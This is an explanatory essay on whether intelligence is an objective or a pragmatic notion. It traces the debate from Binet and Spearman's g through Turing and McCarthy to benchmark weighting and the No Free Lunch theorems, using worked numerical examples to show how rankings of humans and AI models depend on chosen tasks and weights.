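# Whether intelligence is an objective or a pragmatic notion, and what follows for ranking humans and machines

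## What "objective" and "pragmatic" mean when said of intelligence

Intelligence usually means the ability, or set of abilities, to learn, reason, solve problems and adapt to new situations. Psychologists have tested it in people since the early twentieth century, biologists compare it across species, and computer scientists have tried for about seventy years to build it into machines. These fields have never agreed on a definition. People still rank by intelligence, saying that one child is brighter than another, that crows are cleverer than pigeons, or that this year's AI model is smarter than last year's.

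There are two broad views of what a ranking of humans and machines by intelligence measures. On the objective view, intelligence has one correct standard, whatever anyone's purposes are, and tests approximate it well or badly. On the pragmatic view, a measure of intelligence is meaningful only relative to a stated use, such as a set of tasks and goals that someone cares about.

Take the sentence "this AI model is smarter than a doctor". People now have figures to back it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented MAI-DxO, which runs several AI "doctors" as a panel that orders tests and debates before it settles on a diagnosis. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gave the results under a headline that opens with the words "better than a doctor". On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* the system was right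 83% of the time. General physicians managed 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and web searches. On emergency admissions the system led by 80% to 47%. Someone can accept every one of these figures and still doubt the sentence, because it raises four separate questions:

1. Is there a real property behind the word, which the model and the doctor have whether or not anybody tests them for it?
2. Does that property fit on one scale, so that any two systems come out as more, less or equally intelligent?
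3. Does the scale stay the same whatever anyone wants to use it for?
4. Is the ranking value-neutral, meaning that it requires no moral, political or social judgement about what is good or important?

The objective view requires intelligence to be a real property with a single scale that does not depend on purposes. It does not strictly require the concept to be value-neutral. "Cruel" is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, yet someone might think there is one correct standard of cruelty. "Intelligent" may also be a thick concept.

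A bird that finds its buried seeds months later and a bat that hunts by echo both have real abilities, but we don't have to say which is more intelligent. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of researchers, presents a strong argument that intelligence lies on a spectrum, which it credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It also presents the primatologist Frans de Waal's objection that kinds of cognition can differ without forming a hierarchy. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that if forms of intelligence are not comparable, there is no basis for talking about an optimal algorithm for intelligence.

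Even a single real attribute may have an order without being a quantity. Mineralogists rank hardness from 1 to 10 by which mineral scratches which, and the gap between 3 and 4 on that scale need not equal the gap between 8 and 9. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argued that psychologists who claim to measure an attribute must show that it is a quantity and build a procedure for estimating how much of it a person has. In Michell's view, they adopted a loose definition of measurement that let them concentrate on the procedure. Other psychometricians reply that their statistical models indirectly test whether ability is a quantity, because a model that treats it as one can fail to fit people's answers.

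People also use some single scales purely because they are handy. In *Size Matters*, the statistician David Hand (2007) gives the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up 0, 1 or 2 points each for complexion, heart rate, breathing, reflexes and muscle tone. A midwife can rely on the total without believing that the five signs reflect one underlying quantity.

### Three senses of "objective"

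The philosopher Heather Douglas (2013) distinguishes eight senses of "objectivity" in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* and argues that none reduces to another. Three senses matter most for intelligence, and they don't map exactly onto Douglas's eight.

One sense of "objective" is independence from minds. Mountains and molecules exist whether or not anybody experiences them, while pains and itches exist only for someone who feels them. In *Searle vs Lawson*, the philosopher John Searle calls the first kind ontologically objective and the second ontologically subjective. Read strictly, this sense would rule out much of what psychologists study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, realists about measurement use a weaker sense that allows for mental properties. They mean that a property does not depend on the beliefs, conventions or methods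 of the people measuring it. A patient's pain exists only for the patient, but the nurse's opinion of it does not change how much it hurts. A person's memory span could be objective in the same way.

An objective property must also be independent of the user's purposes. A rod is 1.3 metres long for both a tailor and a bridge builder, even if only one of them has a use for it. Likewise, on the objective view, there is one right answer to how intelligent a candidate is, even if a hospital and a chess club care about different abilities.

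The remaining sense is reproducibility, which Douglas calls procedural objectivity. A procedure is objective in this sense if it gives the same result whoever carries it out. A multiple-choice exam is the standard example, since any clerk with the answer key will arrive at the same mark. Test scores are most clearly objective in this sense, which is also where the confusion starts.

Suppose an exam has forty vocabulary questions and ten on mentally rotating shapes, and every marker agrees on every total. A school of architecture might have reversed those numbers. Its markers would also agree on every total, but the totals would rank the candidates differently. Markers can agree only after somebody has chosen the questions, so a test can be fully reproducible and still depend on what its makers wanted to know. The same is true of a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers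 use to compare AI systems. If two laboratories run a benchmark on the same model and get the same number, they have shown that the procedure is stable, but not that the tasks were the right ones.

Douglas makes the parallel point about values. Fixed rules remove the marker's own judgement, but the choice of inputs and of pass marks still reflects somebody's view of what is important, so that values end up "encoded in the processes themselves". (Douglas's labels differ slightly from the usage above. A process with no values in it is "value-free" for Douglas, who keeps "value-neutral" for a balanced position among competing values.)

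None of this refutes the objective view. Its defenders can argue from convergence, which is a better argument than reproducibility. If methods that differ in design and purpose keep giving the same answer, a natural explanation is that they all respond to the same fact. The encyclopedia lists this among the standard arguments for realism about measurement, along with the observation that scientists talk of error and accuracy, which makes little sense unless there is a true value. As Douglas warns, the argument from convergence is only as good as the independence of the methods. If people with the same schooling wrote ten tests for the same schools, agreement among those tests would be weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent ones.

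### What the pragmatic view claims

Hand distinguishes two parts of measurement. The representational part copies relations in the world into relations between numbers. A heavier pebble stretches a spring further, so it gets a bigger number; if two pebbles together balance a third, their numbers add up to its number. The pragmatic part consists of choices that the facts leave open. Measuring weight is almost entirely representational. Intelligence is different, because nobody can combine two people's intelligence as they can combine two pebbles, or even order people by it in any simple way. Psychologists instead score performance on tasks such as solving reasoning problems and handling symbols, and infer an unseen variable from the results. Their theory and their choice of tasks implicitly define what they mean by intelligence. Hand (2017), in *Measuring sticks*, says of heavily pragmatic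 measures that one is "simultaneously measuring and defining the concept", and warns that people easily forget that a useful number may not stand for anything real.

This falls short of the full pragmatic view. On Hand's account, all measurement mixes the two ingredients. The fact that people choose a method does not show that no method is correct, and temperature is a hard case for anyone who thinks it does. Early instruments showed only that one thing was hotter than another. Because different fluids expanded at different rates, the physicist Ernst Mach could argue that no fact settled which of them expanded evenly until people adopted one as the standard. Physicists still arrived at the Kelvin scale, which has a true zero and meaningful ratios. A defender of the objective view can hope that the measurement of intelligence will develop the same way. Those who hold the pragmatic view expect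 that it won't, because they think there is no single thing for better instruments to measure.

The pragmatic view also differs from operationalism, the doctrine that a concept means only the operations that measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who gave its strongest statement in 1927, was willing to say that length measured by ruler and length measured by light pulse are two concepts. Applied to AI, this would make intelligence on one benchmark a different thing from intelligence on another, and a high score on either could never be misleading. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) points out that a consistent operationalist cannot use purely empirical measures to show that different instruments measure the same property.

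On the pragmatic view, facts still settle how well a measure serves a stated purpose. The philosopher Wendy Parker develops this idea for scientific models in *Model Evaluation*. On an "adequacy-for-purpose" view, people should judge a model by its fitness for a particular job. A hospital that hired diagnosticians by chess rating would be making a mistake, and the mistake would show up in its patients' outcomes. Searle's reply to relativism helps here, although he was answering relativism about truth in general. Every statement comes from some point of view, but that does not make it a matter of opinion. It is still a fact that the system got 83% of those 304 medical cases right, even though somebody chose the cases.

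In practice, the pragmatic view can be the stricter of the two. If the purpose is to do a doctor's job, a test of written cases leaves a lot out. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* covers another 2026 study that put an AI model ahead of physicians, and reports the researchers' caution that clinical decisions also depend on reading images and assessing patients at the bedside. The doctors in Microsoft's comparison were internists and generalists, and 박 reports the objection that specialists or teams handle cases this hard in real hospitals. These points don't change the scores, but both count against "smarter than a doctor" for someone deciding who should staff a ward.

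### A worked example

Suppose a human, a machine and a third system each attempt three tasks, scored from 0 to 1. Each one's overall score is the average of its task scores, weighted by how much each task counts. If the human scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and the tasks have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the human's overall score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.74.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
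|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Machine | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Third system | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

The human beats the machine in one column of totals and loses badly in the other, although their abilities are the same in both. The human scores 0.3 higher than the machine on task A and 0.6 lower on task C, while task B makes no difference, so the human leads when A's weight is more than twice C's. An objective ranking of the two therefore requires a fact, true for everyone, about how much A matters compared with C. On the pragmatic view, there is no such fact until somebody says what the ranking is for.

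The third system comes last in both columns, and it would come last under any other positive weights, because the human and the machine each beat it on every task. One system dominates another when it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. People with different purposes must then agree on the order of the two systems, provided they care about these tasks and want high scores on them. Dominance leaves many pairs unranked, including the human and the machine here. It also depends on the list of tasks. If the third system were the best of the three on some task D, it would no longer be dominated once D was added, and leaving D off the list is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

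Averaging also assumes that, before weighting, a point on one task is worth the same as a point on another. Suppose task C consists of 100 problems, of which the human solves 30, the machine 90 and the third system 20. With equal weights on A, B and C, the machine leads the human by 0.73 to 0.63. If the makers of task C then add 200 easy problems that all three solve, the scores on C become 0.77, 0.97 and 0.73, and the human leads by 0.79 to 0.76 with the same weights. The order on task C has not changed. Hand makes the general point that if numbers represent only an order, stretching the scale while preserving that order can reverse which of two groups has the higher average. Dominance still ranks the third system last, because it uses only the order within each task.

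### Goals in the definitions

Weights reflect what someone wants done, and some definitions of intelligence also refer to what someone wants. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some form of "goal" or "success" appears in 10 of the AI researchers' definitions, 3 of the psychologists' and none of the collective ones. Also counting "end", "objective" and "purposefully" raises the total from 13 to 17.

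The count somewhat understates the matter, because "solve problems" and "adapt" also presuppose that some outcomes are better than others. A few psychologists refer to values openly. Howard Gardner's definition, for example, requires problems or products "that are valued within one or more cultural settings". Still, goals are much more prominent in AI than in psychology, though some recent work in AI does without them. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) objects that programs that generate images or videos often have no clear environment to act in. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) offers a measure that leaves goals unspecified, but it relies on outputs being correct for their context, and someone has to define what counts as correct.

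Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to argue that any one definition of intelligence is objectively correct. The one they drew from their collection of definitions equates intelligence with how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It does not specify which goals and environments count or how much weight each should have, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they try to settle this with a formula.

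## From mental tests to Turing, 1904 to 1979: a real quantity or a convenient judgement

A century before Legg and Hutter wrote down their formula, psychologists were looking for a standard of intelligence that didn't depend on anyone's choice, and some hoped to find it in test scores. The English psychologist Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, set out to determine intelligence "in a definite objective manner" and to find a precise way of measuring it. The French psychologist Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, had the smaller aim of telling whether a child was developing normally or needed special teaching.

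### Binet's scale for schoolchildren

France had made primary school compulsory, and new classes were about to open for children who could not keep up. Someone had to select the children, and Binet did not trust the usual methods. Physicians listened to the parents and hardly looked at the child. Parents who wanted their child to stay in the ordinary school would insist that the child understood everything. Others, tempted by an institution with free board and lodging, might even coach their child to seem slow.

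So Binet and the physician Théodore Simon put together a series of short tests in order of difficulty. None of them required reading or writing, and a session lasted at most twenty minutes. In the easiest test, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. In a slightly harder one, the child had to tell a piece of chocolate from a block of white wood. Binet and Simon tried out many tests at the Salpêtrière hospital and in Paris primary schools, and dropped those that weren't useful.

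Binet acknowledged that, strictly speaking, the scale "does not permit the measure of the intelligence", because intellectual qualities cannot be laid on top of one another like two planks. It ranks children, and for practical purposes the ranking serves as a measure. The mineralogists' hardness scale likewise only ranks minerals. Binet also declined to say why a child was behind, or whether the child would catch up.

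This is close to the pragmatic view, but Binet did not hold it consistently. He also believed that intelligence has a core, which he called judgment or good sense, and he wanted the tests to measure a child's natural intelligence apart from schooling. If judgment is the core, sharp senses hardly matter, and Binet took the evident intelligence of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof.

Spearman concluded nearly the opposite. By his figures, few activities revealed general intelligence better than telling two almost identical musical notes apart. A few minutes of this seemed almost as good a guide to a child's intelligence as rank in the arithmetic class. If the choice of tasks is up to the tester, there is no way to say which of the two men was right. Spearman thought he could settle the question from the scores themselves.

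### How Spearman extracted g

Spearman's best data came from 22 boys at a preparatory school, all of whom were learning music. For each pair of activities he calculated a correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of results rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they show no such tendency.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
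| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, so boys who did well at one thing tended to do well at the rest. Psychologists now call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* counts it among the best-established findings in psychology. Spearman also noticed that the correlations almost always shrink towards the right of each row and the bottom of each column. He concluded that every activity draws on one common function, which psychologists came to call g, and on something specific to itself. Some activities draw on the common function much more than others.

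In modern notation, a person's score on test *i* is λᵢ × g + sᵢ. Here g is the person's standing on the general factor, sᵢ is the part specific to that test, and λᵢ is the test's loading, meaning how strongly its scores go with g. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is just the product of their loadings. Take four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, tests 3 and 4 at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and so on. The correlations then obey a strict rule:

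- r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The three products have to be equal, because each contains all four loadings once. A researcher who has only the correlations can also recover the loading of test 1, without deciding beforehand which test is best. In this example, r₁₂ × r₁₃ ÷ r₂₃ = 0.64, which is the square of the loading, 0.8. For Spearman's four school subjects, the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, a fair match for a sample of so few boys. The fit gets worse when tests resemble each other. Spearman found that two Latin papers shared something they did not share with French. Later psychologists added "group factors" for abilities such as verbal or spatial reasoning and put g at the top of the hierarchy.

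Loadings matter for ranking because they supply weights for combining test scores. The best estimate of someone's g weights each test in proportion to λ ÷ (1 − λ²), which for these four tests gives shares of 43%, 26%, 18% and 13%. The objective view requires weights that nobody chose to suit a purpose, and this method seems to produce them. But the weights still depend on which tests were in the battery and who took them. If g is a single common cause, changing the tests should not change it, but otherwise a battery made up mostly of vocabulary tests will produce a g weighted towards verbal ability.

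Spearman was confident that general intelligence was one cause, or at least one thing. He wrote that "there really exists a something" that deserves the name, and that this finding did not depend on the procedure used to test for it. He also separated measuring intelligence from judging how much it matters for a particular job. He proposed that examiners should find out how accurately a paper in Greek syntax measures general intelligence, and then how much general intelligence matters in a given post compared with honesty, zeal or a strong constitution. Candidates for governing a province and for commanding troops would be on the same scale of intelligence, though the two posts might need different amounts of it.

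Spearman's boldest result was that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination coincide completely. In a village school, he had 24 children ranked for intelligence and tested on pitch, light and weight. The rankings correlated with the sensory tests at only 0.38 on average. Noisy measurements lower a correlation, so Spearman corrected for this by dividing by √(0.55 × 0.25), where 0.55 was how well the intelligence rankings agreed with one another and 0.25 was how well the sensory tests did. This gave a correlation of about 1. He checked the formula by having a man and a woman shoot at the same numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to 1.00, as it should have. The shooting test shows that the arithmetic works when the errors are independent, but it can't make up for a sample of only 24 children, in which a small change in the 0.25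 would change the result a lot.

### The same correlations without a general factor

Spearman allowed that the common function might be a "group of functions". From 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many separate, overlapping functions could produce the pattern of correlations that Spearman had attributed to a common one.

Suppose the mind contains 10,000 small, independent causes, each a bit stronger or weaker in any given person. Each test draws on a random selection of them. If test 1 draws on 6,400 and test 2 on 4,900, they will share about 3,136 by chance. The correlation between them is the shared number divided by √(6,400 × 4,900), or 3,136 ÷ 5,600 = 0.56, the same as before. If tests 3 and 4 draw on 3,600 and 2,500 causes, all six correlations match the earlier ones, including their equal products. The model produces these correlations without a general factor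 that acts on every test.

A researcher who analysed these scores would still extract g. It would correspond to the person's total across all 10,000 causes, and test 1 would correlate with that total at exactly 0.8. The total is a real fact about a person, as total wealth is, but it does not produce the scores. It also depends on how the causes are counted. Equal weights are natural here only because the imaginary tests sample every cause with equal probability, and real testers don't choose their questions at random.

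Thomson's model had little influence for a long time. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, people found it hard to understand. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes several revivals since 2009. It argues that the idea is hard to dismiss because nobody seems able to build a test that measures only one attribute. The sampling model implies that the positive correlations would vanish if somebody could.

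Another rival, the mutualism model, assumes that abilities are separate but help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more complicated reasoning, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit plus a quarter of the other's final level. If the natural limits are unrelated and vary equally across people, the final levels will still correlate at about 0.47.

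Mutualism predicts that cognitive abilities help one another grow, and researchers can test this. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25 and had two rounds of results, about eighteen months apart, for 566 of them. Those with better vocabularies at the start made larger gains in reasoning, and the reverse also held. The mutualism model described the changes better than a g-factor model did, and better than a theory in which people use reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. Their simulation showed that data of this kind could have favoured the rival models.

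This is decent evidence that abilities strengthen each other, but it covers only two abilities. Kievit and colleagues also leave open the possibility that this mutual strengthening might amplify correlations that partly have another source. A mixture of g and mutualism would be hard to rule out.

The correlations are not in doubt, and they are useful. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests and predicts school results, job performance, income and longevity. But a single cause, a large pool of overlapping causes and a set of abilities that help each other grow can all produce positive correlations among tests. Inferring one real quantity from the correlations therefore requires further evidence to exclude the alternatives. The argument from convergence is also weaker, since two batteries of tests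 might agree because they sample many of the same causes.

### Boring's slogan and the realist reply

The argument became public in the United States. The army had given recruits intelligence tests during the First World War, and critics disliked the idea that experts could assign people their place in the army and, by extension, in life (History Matters). In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Lippmann (1922) warned readers not to mistake an intelligence test for a ruler or a pair of scales just because it produces numbers. He wrote that people have learned to isolate length and weight wherever they occur, whether in soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules.

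A year later, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, the Harvard psychologist Boring wrote the most famous sentence in the field, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant it as a starting point, although taken alone it sounds like operationalism, with a separate intelligence for each test. The definition would stand only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it through correlation. If some other capacity correlated with the tests, they could conclude that it partly depended on intelligence too.

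Boring accepted a common factor and compared it to power in physics, the amount of work that can be done in a given time. A special ability is like a machine that puts the power to use. This explained how the army could have competent surgeons with low scores. They had the skill, but had presumably taken longer to acquire it. It also explained why no test can measure pure intelligence, since power only shows when it drives a machine. So Boring was closer to Spearman than the slogan suggests. He settled what the word "intelligence" refers to and left its nature as a question for research.

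Later realists thought this was backwards. Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of g in the late twentieth century, held that tests were only ways of measuring g. He pointed out that very different test batteries yield much the same factor, and that g correlates with things the tests do not include, such as reaction times. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom argued that anyone who reads a latent variable model in the usual way is committed to realism, whatever they say about operational definitions. Researchers use such a model to infer an unseen quantity from scores, and the usual reading is that this quantity exists and that differences in it cause differences in the scores.

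Psychometricians call this a reflective model, because the scores reflect the attribute. In a formative model, the scores make up the attribute. The Apgar score for newborn babies is formative, because a weak heartbeat lowers the total but a low total doesn't weaken the heart. In his argument, Borsboom says what has to be true if g is reflective, but he doesn't show that it is.

Borsboom later co-wrote *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014), which partly rehabilitates Boring and defends the pragmatic view of weighting from within psychometrics. It argues that if mutualism is correct, g is an index with no causal role, so there is no point in looking for it in genes or brains. An IQ score is only a weighted sum, and whether to prefer one weighted sum to another is "a pragmatic issue" that depends mainly on how well each predicts what people want to predict.

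The dispute is still open. Most psychologists who study intelligence accept g as a description, and the most common interpretation is still that it is a real mechanism behind the scores. They disagree about what that mechanism is, and candidates include mental energy and mental speed. *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* argues that, after more than a century, reflective accounts still struggle to reconcile the evidence from psychometrics, cognitive psychology and neuroscience. A realist can answer that a real cause may take a long time to identify, as genes did, but this is a weaker position than the one Spearman took in 1904.

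### Why a human factor does not rank a machine

Even if Spearman was right that differences in people's test scores have a single cause, it would not follow that anyone could place a machine on the same scale.

A factor like g comes from differences among people. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no correlations between test scores and no g, yet people could reason as well as they do now. So g is at most something that makes some people better at reasoning than others, not what makes reasoning possible. According to *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, g-theory interprets a statistical construct as a psychological phenomenon within each person. That interpretation needs an argument even for humans, and a further one for machines, which were never in the sample.

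Among people, skill at arithmetic is a fair sign of a good vocabulary. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone but has no vocabulary. Its skill is real, but it doesn't indicate anything about its other abilities, because whatever links arithmetic to vocabulary in people is missing. Applying the weights that Spearman's method produces wouldn't help, because they reflect how abilities go together in people. There is no reason for them to be right for something whose abilities go together differently or not at all.

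Boring made this point about animals. A rat that learns a maze shows a special ability, but the maze isn't an intelligence test unless it correlates with one. The same rule applies to machines. Researchers could give many tests to many AI models and extract a general factor from the results, but that factor would describe only differences among models. They would still have to show measurement invariance, meaning that the tests measure the same thing on the same scale in models and in people. Lippmann's foot rule can measure both soldiers and bricks, but nothing in the first half-century of mental testing showed that an intelligence test could measure such different things on one scale.

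### Turing's observer and Turing's game

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, the British mathematician Alan Turing described intelligence as an "emotional" concept. Whether people see intelligence in a thing's behaviour, he wrote, depends as much on their "own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One observer could therefore call a machine intelligent while another, who had found out the rules it follows, would not.

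*Turing’s Three Senses of ‘Emotional’*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, connects Turing's remark with response-dependence. On a response-dependence theory, something is red only if it looks red to people, so a description of the light alone leaves out part of what "red" means. The theory treats beauty the same way. If intelligence is like this, it depends on minds but need not depend on anyone's purposes, just as a tomato is red for both the cook and the painter. Turing's remark therefore challenges the objective view by tying intelligence to how observers respond, whereas the pragmatic view challenges it by tying a measure of intelligence to what users want.

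Two years later, Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took up the question "Can machines think?" and promptly dropped it. To settle it from the ordinary meaning of the words would require something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. In its place he put a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Then a machine takes the man's part. The new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. (In the version Turing discusses later in the paper, the machine plays against a man.)

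The rules of Turing's game involve a choice of what should count. Typed questions can cover almost any subject, from sonnets to chess endings, but appearance and speed of movement get no weight because the players can't see or hear each other. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He defended the choice as a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities.

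In one of Turing's sample exchanges for the imitation game, a player takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the sum wrong by a hundred. A machine that answered instantly and correctly would give itself away, so Turing expected it to make mistakes on purpose. He admitted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still be nothing like a man. He called this objection "a very strong one", and replied only that it needn't trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play the game well. Failing the game therefore proves little, although success is evidence of intelligence. The game can show that a machine has matched people in conversation, but it can't rank machines that surpass them.

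Turing thought the original question, whether machines can think, was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he did not claim to have found what intelligence really is. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He also expected language to change enough by the end of the century that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. His friend Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician, said Turing meant the paper less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as propaganda to make people take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently.

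### McCarthy's thermostat

By the 1970s computer scientists had working programs, and many openly tied intelligence to purposes. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, wrote in 1976 that they measured a system's intelligence by "its ability to achieve stated ends" in a varied and difficult environment. This measure requires someone to say what the ends are.

John McCarthy, another founder, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that talk of a machine's beliefs and wants is sometimes correct, and sometimes the only practical way to express what is known about its state. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

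McCarthy's notorious example was a thermostat. He said it can have three beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo. McCarthy conceded that nobody needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat and that he had chosen the example partly to provoke. But he also described wondering, when his own house got too hot upstairs, whether one thermostat wrongly believed that the upstairs was cold or another wrongly believed that the water was cold. In fact, the controller had tried to turn the water off but couldn't because a valve had stuck.

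Ascribing beliefs to a system becomes more useful as the system grows more complex. Someone with the full listing of a large program could in principle simulate everything it will do, but the simulation might be a billion times too slow. It is quicker to suppose that the system believes a user has run out of computer time, and then check. The philosopher Frasca-Spada, in *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, calls McCarthy's reasons "splendidly pragmatic".

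McCarthy did, however, limit which beliefs people could ascribe to a machine. A good set of beliefs should be reasonably consistent, change sensibly with new information, and explain the machine's behaviour as a way of reaching its goals. If two sets explain the behaviour equally well, the smaller is better, which is why a stone gets no beliefs. McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cipher. Nobody proves that a solution is unique, but people almost never find two quite different solutions unless the message is very short. He expected the same of beliefs ascribed to any system of practical interest.

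This is a useful model for the pragmatic view because it shows how a description people adopt for convenience can still be wrong. Searle, whose Chinese room argument appeared the next year, objected that the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that doesn't distinguish them has failed. McCarthy could reply that his theory does distinguish them, by how many beliefs each has and how complicated they are. That answers an objection about usefulness better than it answers Searle, who was asking whether the thermostat really believes anything. Even if McCarthy's criteria do settle which beliefs a machine has, they don't provide a scale for ranking machines by intelligence.

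### Chess and the moving standard

If intelligence depends partly on the observer, people may change the standard whenever a machine meets it. Researchers call this the AI effect, and a popular version is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Turing noted in 1950 that when people learn how a machine does something they thought impossible, they aren't impressed, because they think the method is "really rather base".

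Chess is the standard case. Many people had treated skill at chess as a sign of high intelligence, and early chess programs as first steps towards thinking machines. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Critics answered that the machine had won by brute force, searching huge numbers of positions, and understood nothing.

Part of this change of mind was reasonable. Deep Blue's win still stood, but people stopped treating skill at chess as a sign of general ability. In humans, the two go together: a chess champion can also read a contract, follow a joke and find the way home. Deep Blue could do none of those things, so it showed that a machine can play superb chess without general ability, much as the calculator had shown for arithmetic.

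The complaint about brute force is weaker. It is fair if the method helps to predict where the machine will fail. Searching through positions works well when the rules are fixed and winning is well defined, so there was good reason to expect that it would not carry over to conversation. But often people mean only that the machine no longer seems clever once they know how it works. In a passage that Frasca-Spada quotes, Daniel Dennett points out that saying Kasparov plays by "intuition" just means that nobody knows how he does it. A programmer could give a computer the same intuition by denying it access to its own workings, and it would be strange if that made the computer more intelligent.

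People can also give a machine more credit when they don't understand its method. Researchers used a neural network to search a library of known compounds for new antibiotics, and it picked out halicin, which doesn't work the way ordinary antibiotics do. They apparently could not reconstruct how the network had identified it. Frasca-Spada asks whether people are inclined to call such results creative because they don't understand them. Deep Blue gets less credit than the network because people know how Deep Blue works, as Turing's remark about the two observers would lead one to expect.

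The charge of moving the goalposts is only sometimes fair, and it can be tested. A critic who says that chess isn't enough should name in advance other things that an intelligent system ought to be able to do. If the machine fails at them, the critic had a real standard all along and chess was a poor test of it. If the machine succeeds and the critic then objects to how it works, without predicting any further failure, the critic has moved the standard. The objective view allows some honest revision of this kind, since physicists also revised their thermometers, but the fact that people were so sure about chess is evidence against it. Deep Blue's critics could easily name tasks it would fail, because there was so much it could not do. They would have to look harder for such a task if a system could play chess, diagnose patients and write software.

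## The search for one formula that ranks all agents, from 1997

How much a failed task counts against a machine's intelligence depends on how much the task matters, and someone has to decide that. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that if every possible task gets the same weight, which might seem fairest, all optimization methods score the same on average.

### Why equal weights rank nothing

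Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied programs that search a set of options for a good one. They showed that any two search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

Three boxes, A, B and C, may each hold a coin or be empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. Two searchers may each open two boxes. The first always opens A and then B. The second opens A, then B if A held a coin and C if it didn't. Over the eight arrangements, each searcher finds a total of eight coins. Using what was found in A doesn't help, because if every arrangement counts equally, the contents of A give no information about B or C.

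The rule does help if the coins follow certain patterns. If B always matches A and C is always the opposite, only two arrangements are possible, and across them the subtle searcher finds three coins and the plodder finds two. But if C always matches A and B is always the opposite, the plodder finds two coins and the subtle searcher finds one.

The theorem covers any number of options. Write f for the problem, a for the method, and d for the results that the method has seen after looking at m different options. Then, for any two methods,

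Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over every possible problem f. However anyone scores the results, the averages will be equal. Someone looking for the highest point in a landscape would do as well, over all possible landscapes, by making for lower ground as by making for higher ground.

Scientists often choose among methods by testing them on held-back data and keeping whichever does best. Wolpert (2020) notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, over all possible problems, keeping whichever does worst would succeed just as often.

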